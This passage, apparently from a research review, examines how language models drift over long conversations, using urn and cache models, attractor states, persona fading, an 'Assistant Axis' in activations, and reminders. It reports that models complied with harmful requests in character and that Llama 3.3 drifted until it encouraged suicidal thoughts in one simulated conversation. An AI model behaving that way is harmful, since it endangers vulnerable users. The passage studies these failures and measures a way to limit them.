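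*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) provides similar evidence. In real conversations, models often did about as well with a shortened history as with the full one. On math problems spread over several turns, removing the model's earlier replies partly restored its performance, presumably because some contained premature answers that it would otherwise have followed.

### Random lock-in or a common destination

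Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested an urn model on groups of chatbots. Five copies of a chatbot answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. The theory treats each copy as an urn with one colour of ball for each possible answer, and every answer the copy reads adds a ball of that colour. Choi and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, debate does not change the average belief in the right answer.

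The measured average accuracy of the copies was also roughly flat from round to round. In an urn, copies that come to agree also share their mistakes, so a vote among them helps less. For Qwen2.5-7B, a majority vote was right 76.9% of the time before any debate, averaged over seven tests, and 70.5% after five rounds in which every copy read all the others. This is probably the best evidence for an urn in dialogue. But it comes from short exchanges about questions with a few possible answers, and a flat average doesn't rule out discounting with a fading prior.

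In open-ended conversations, by contrast, different models' replies can drift apart. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, two copies of the same model debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, starting from a neutral statement. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar replies had similar lists. Replies from different models started close together and then separated into a region for each model. In squared distance, the gap between each model's final replies and those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own replies around their centre.

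When the researchers repeated selected debates with new random seeds, the models ended up in much the same regions. The pattern also held when neutral roles replaced the opposing ones. If a plain urn had produced these conversations, repeated runs of one model would have ended up in scattered places. A cache with a fixed static component fits better, because its output returns to the static component's value, which can differ between models. But the static component doesn't depend on recency, so recency wouldn't explain where the conversations end up.

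A different urn model could also lead separate conversations to the same outcome. The paper cites Anthropic's report that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk, moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to exchanges of symbols in more than 90% of conversations. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly intensified version of what it receives. In a Pólya urn, a tendency of 55% stays at 55% on average. But suppose that a behaviour with share x of the text so far appears in the next reply with probability x²/(x² + (1 − x)²). A share of 55% then gives a probability of 60%, and 60% gives 69%. A small bias present in every conversation would usually grow into the same outcome. This is still a kind of recency account, but it gives earlier text a stronger effect than any of the caches that speech researchers used.

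When two different models debated each other, each usually moved part of the way towards the other's usual region. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way on average and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%, which suggests they gave their partner's text different weights. An urn model can account for this if Haiku has larger pseudo-counts. But the models also moved off the line between the two regions, by roughly 80% of the distance between them, and an urn model can't explain this as easily. A mixture of two styles should lie on that line, although random variation in 384 dimensions would account for some of this movement.

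The opening of a conversation can also have a lasting effect. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared conversations between chatbots with human ones and found that keywords from the first seven turns stayed important for longer in the chatbot conversations. An urn model predicts this because early words have the most time to be repeated. A fast-decaying cache predicts it only if the speakers keep repeating the word.

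### The pull of the default character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied models playing fictional characters. Over a conversation, the models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers the same model gave with no character. The models at first complied with harmful requests more often in character than without one, but they came to refuse nearly as often as the conversation went on, so drift doesn't always make a chatbot less safe.

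The users wrote like people asking for recipes, and the models started to write like assistants answering them. A cache that copies the user would instead predict that the models start to write like the users. The interviews are even harder to explain by recency alone, because both the questions and the replies kept bringing up the character. If only the number of examples mattered, the character should have held steady or grown stronger, but it faded. The discounted model with a fixed habit does predict a decline here, because its habit never loses weight. It could also explain why the character of the student with ADHD faded.

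But chatbots do drift away from their default, so they can't always be returning to it. Lu and colleagues measured this drift inside three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under several prompts. They averaged the model's internal activations for each role it played fully, then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the default Assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how Assistant-like the model is at that moment.

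Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user for up to 15 turns. The models moved well away from the Assistant in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, but not in coding or writing. So the default can't be the only influence, and the content of the conversation can push a chatbot in either direction. *ContextEcho* did find drift in coding, but it interrupted much longer sessions with questions about the model's preferences, whereas Lu and colleagues looked at replies to the coding requests themselves.

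It is less clear how much of the conversation matters. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply quite well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message, which would be an extreme form of recency. But much of the fit could come from differences in subject between conversations, since messages about code are very different from messages about grief, and messages within one conversation tend to be alike.

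*Persistent Personas?* ended both kinds of dialogue with the same questionnaire. The answers still depended on what had come before, so the latest message can't be the only thing that matters.

To test whether position on the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues limited how far a model could move. If h is the model's activation, v is the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed, they replaced h with

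h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

This leaves h unchanged when its position is above τ and moves it back to τ when it is below. On prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, the limit cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and the limit reduced this too.

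The limit leaves the context intact and changes only how the model acts on it, as did zeroing weights in the work by Orgad and colleagues. Most of the evidence also comes from single prompts rather than long conversations, so it is more informative about drift's possible effects than about its causes. The axis also may not be the only one of its kind. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar direction from Assistant and role-play prompts, but used it only to measure. In *ContextEcho*, pushing a model along one such axis did not reproduce the change in its replies.

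### What reminders can and can't undo

If old instructions fade because they are far back in the text, repeating them should help. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations with the simulated student, each 28 turns long. In some conversations the student received the full description of its character again, in others a two-sentence reminder to stay in character, and in others an instruction about particular behaviours that had faded. The software removed each reminder after one reply.

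| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| Full description | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| Particular behaviours | 87% | 18.9 |

A recency account predicts that reminders help and that a full description helps more than two sentences. It also predicts a lasting benefit, because the reply that follows a reminder stays in the conversation as a fresh example of the character. There was little sign of a lasting benefit. With reminders on a fixed schedule, the score hardly changed over stretches that included a reminder but fell by about 5 points over stretches that didn't. The drop looks somewhat worse than it was because it includes the early decline before any reminders. Still, the student's own replies seem to have done little to keep it in character.

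The success of the instructions about particular behaviours is harder to interpret. They were only two to four sentences long, so if word count determined their effect, they should have been weaker than the full description. But the model that wrote them could see the student's score on each of the 18 symptoms that the judges were rating, so it could target those symptoms directly. Timing mattered less, and waiting until the score had moved by about four points was no better overall than following a fixed schedule, perhaps because the drift had already happened by then.

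In the coding sessions, a single exchange of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back close to the top of the scale. The preceding text was around 30,000 characters, or perhaps 7,500 tokens, so a cache that weighted every token equally would have given the exchange about 1% of the weight. Weighting recent text much more heavily could explain the exchange's effect. So could its wording, since the exchange stated outright that the model had no aesthetic preferences. In a test of whether models kept to a required output format, an exchange that didn't mention the persona worked equally well, so the benefit may come partly from any short, clear interruption.

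Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift reaches an equilibrium even without reminders. They had models play customers of a shop or an airline, and measured how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for ideal behaviour. The divergence, D, stayed fairly level over the conversation. They fitted its change from one turn to the next as

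change = a + bD

When b is negative, D tends to move toward −a/b from either side and settles around it. For Llama-3.1-8B, this level was 20.4. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6, but in some cases the drift later resumed.

A discounted cache with a fixed prior would settle in much the same way. But the fit can't show that anything pulls the model back. If D were pure noise around a constant level, b would also be about −1, because a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one. Much of the level may also just reflect the difference between Llama and GPT-4.1, which would be present from the first turn. The simulated student's symptoms were still declining after 28 turns, so some characters may not settle so soon.
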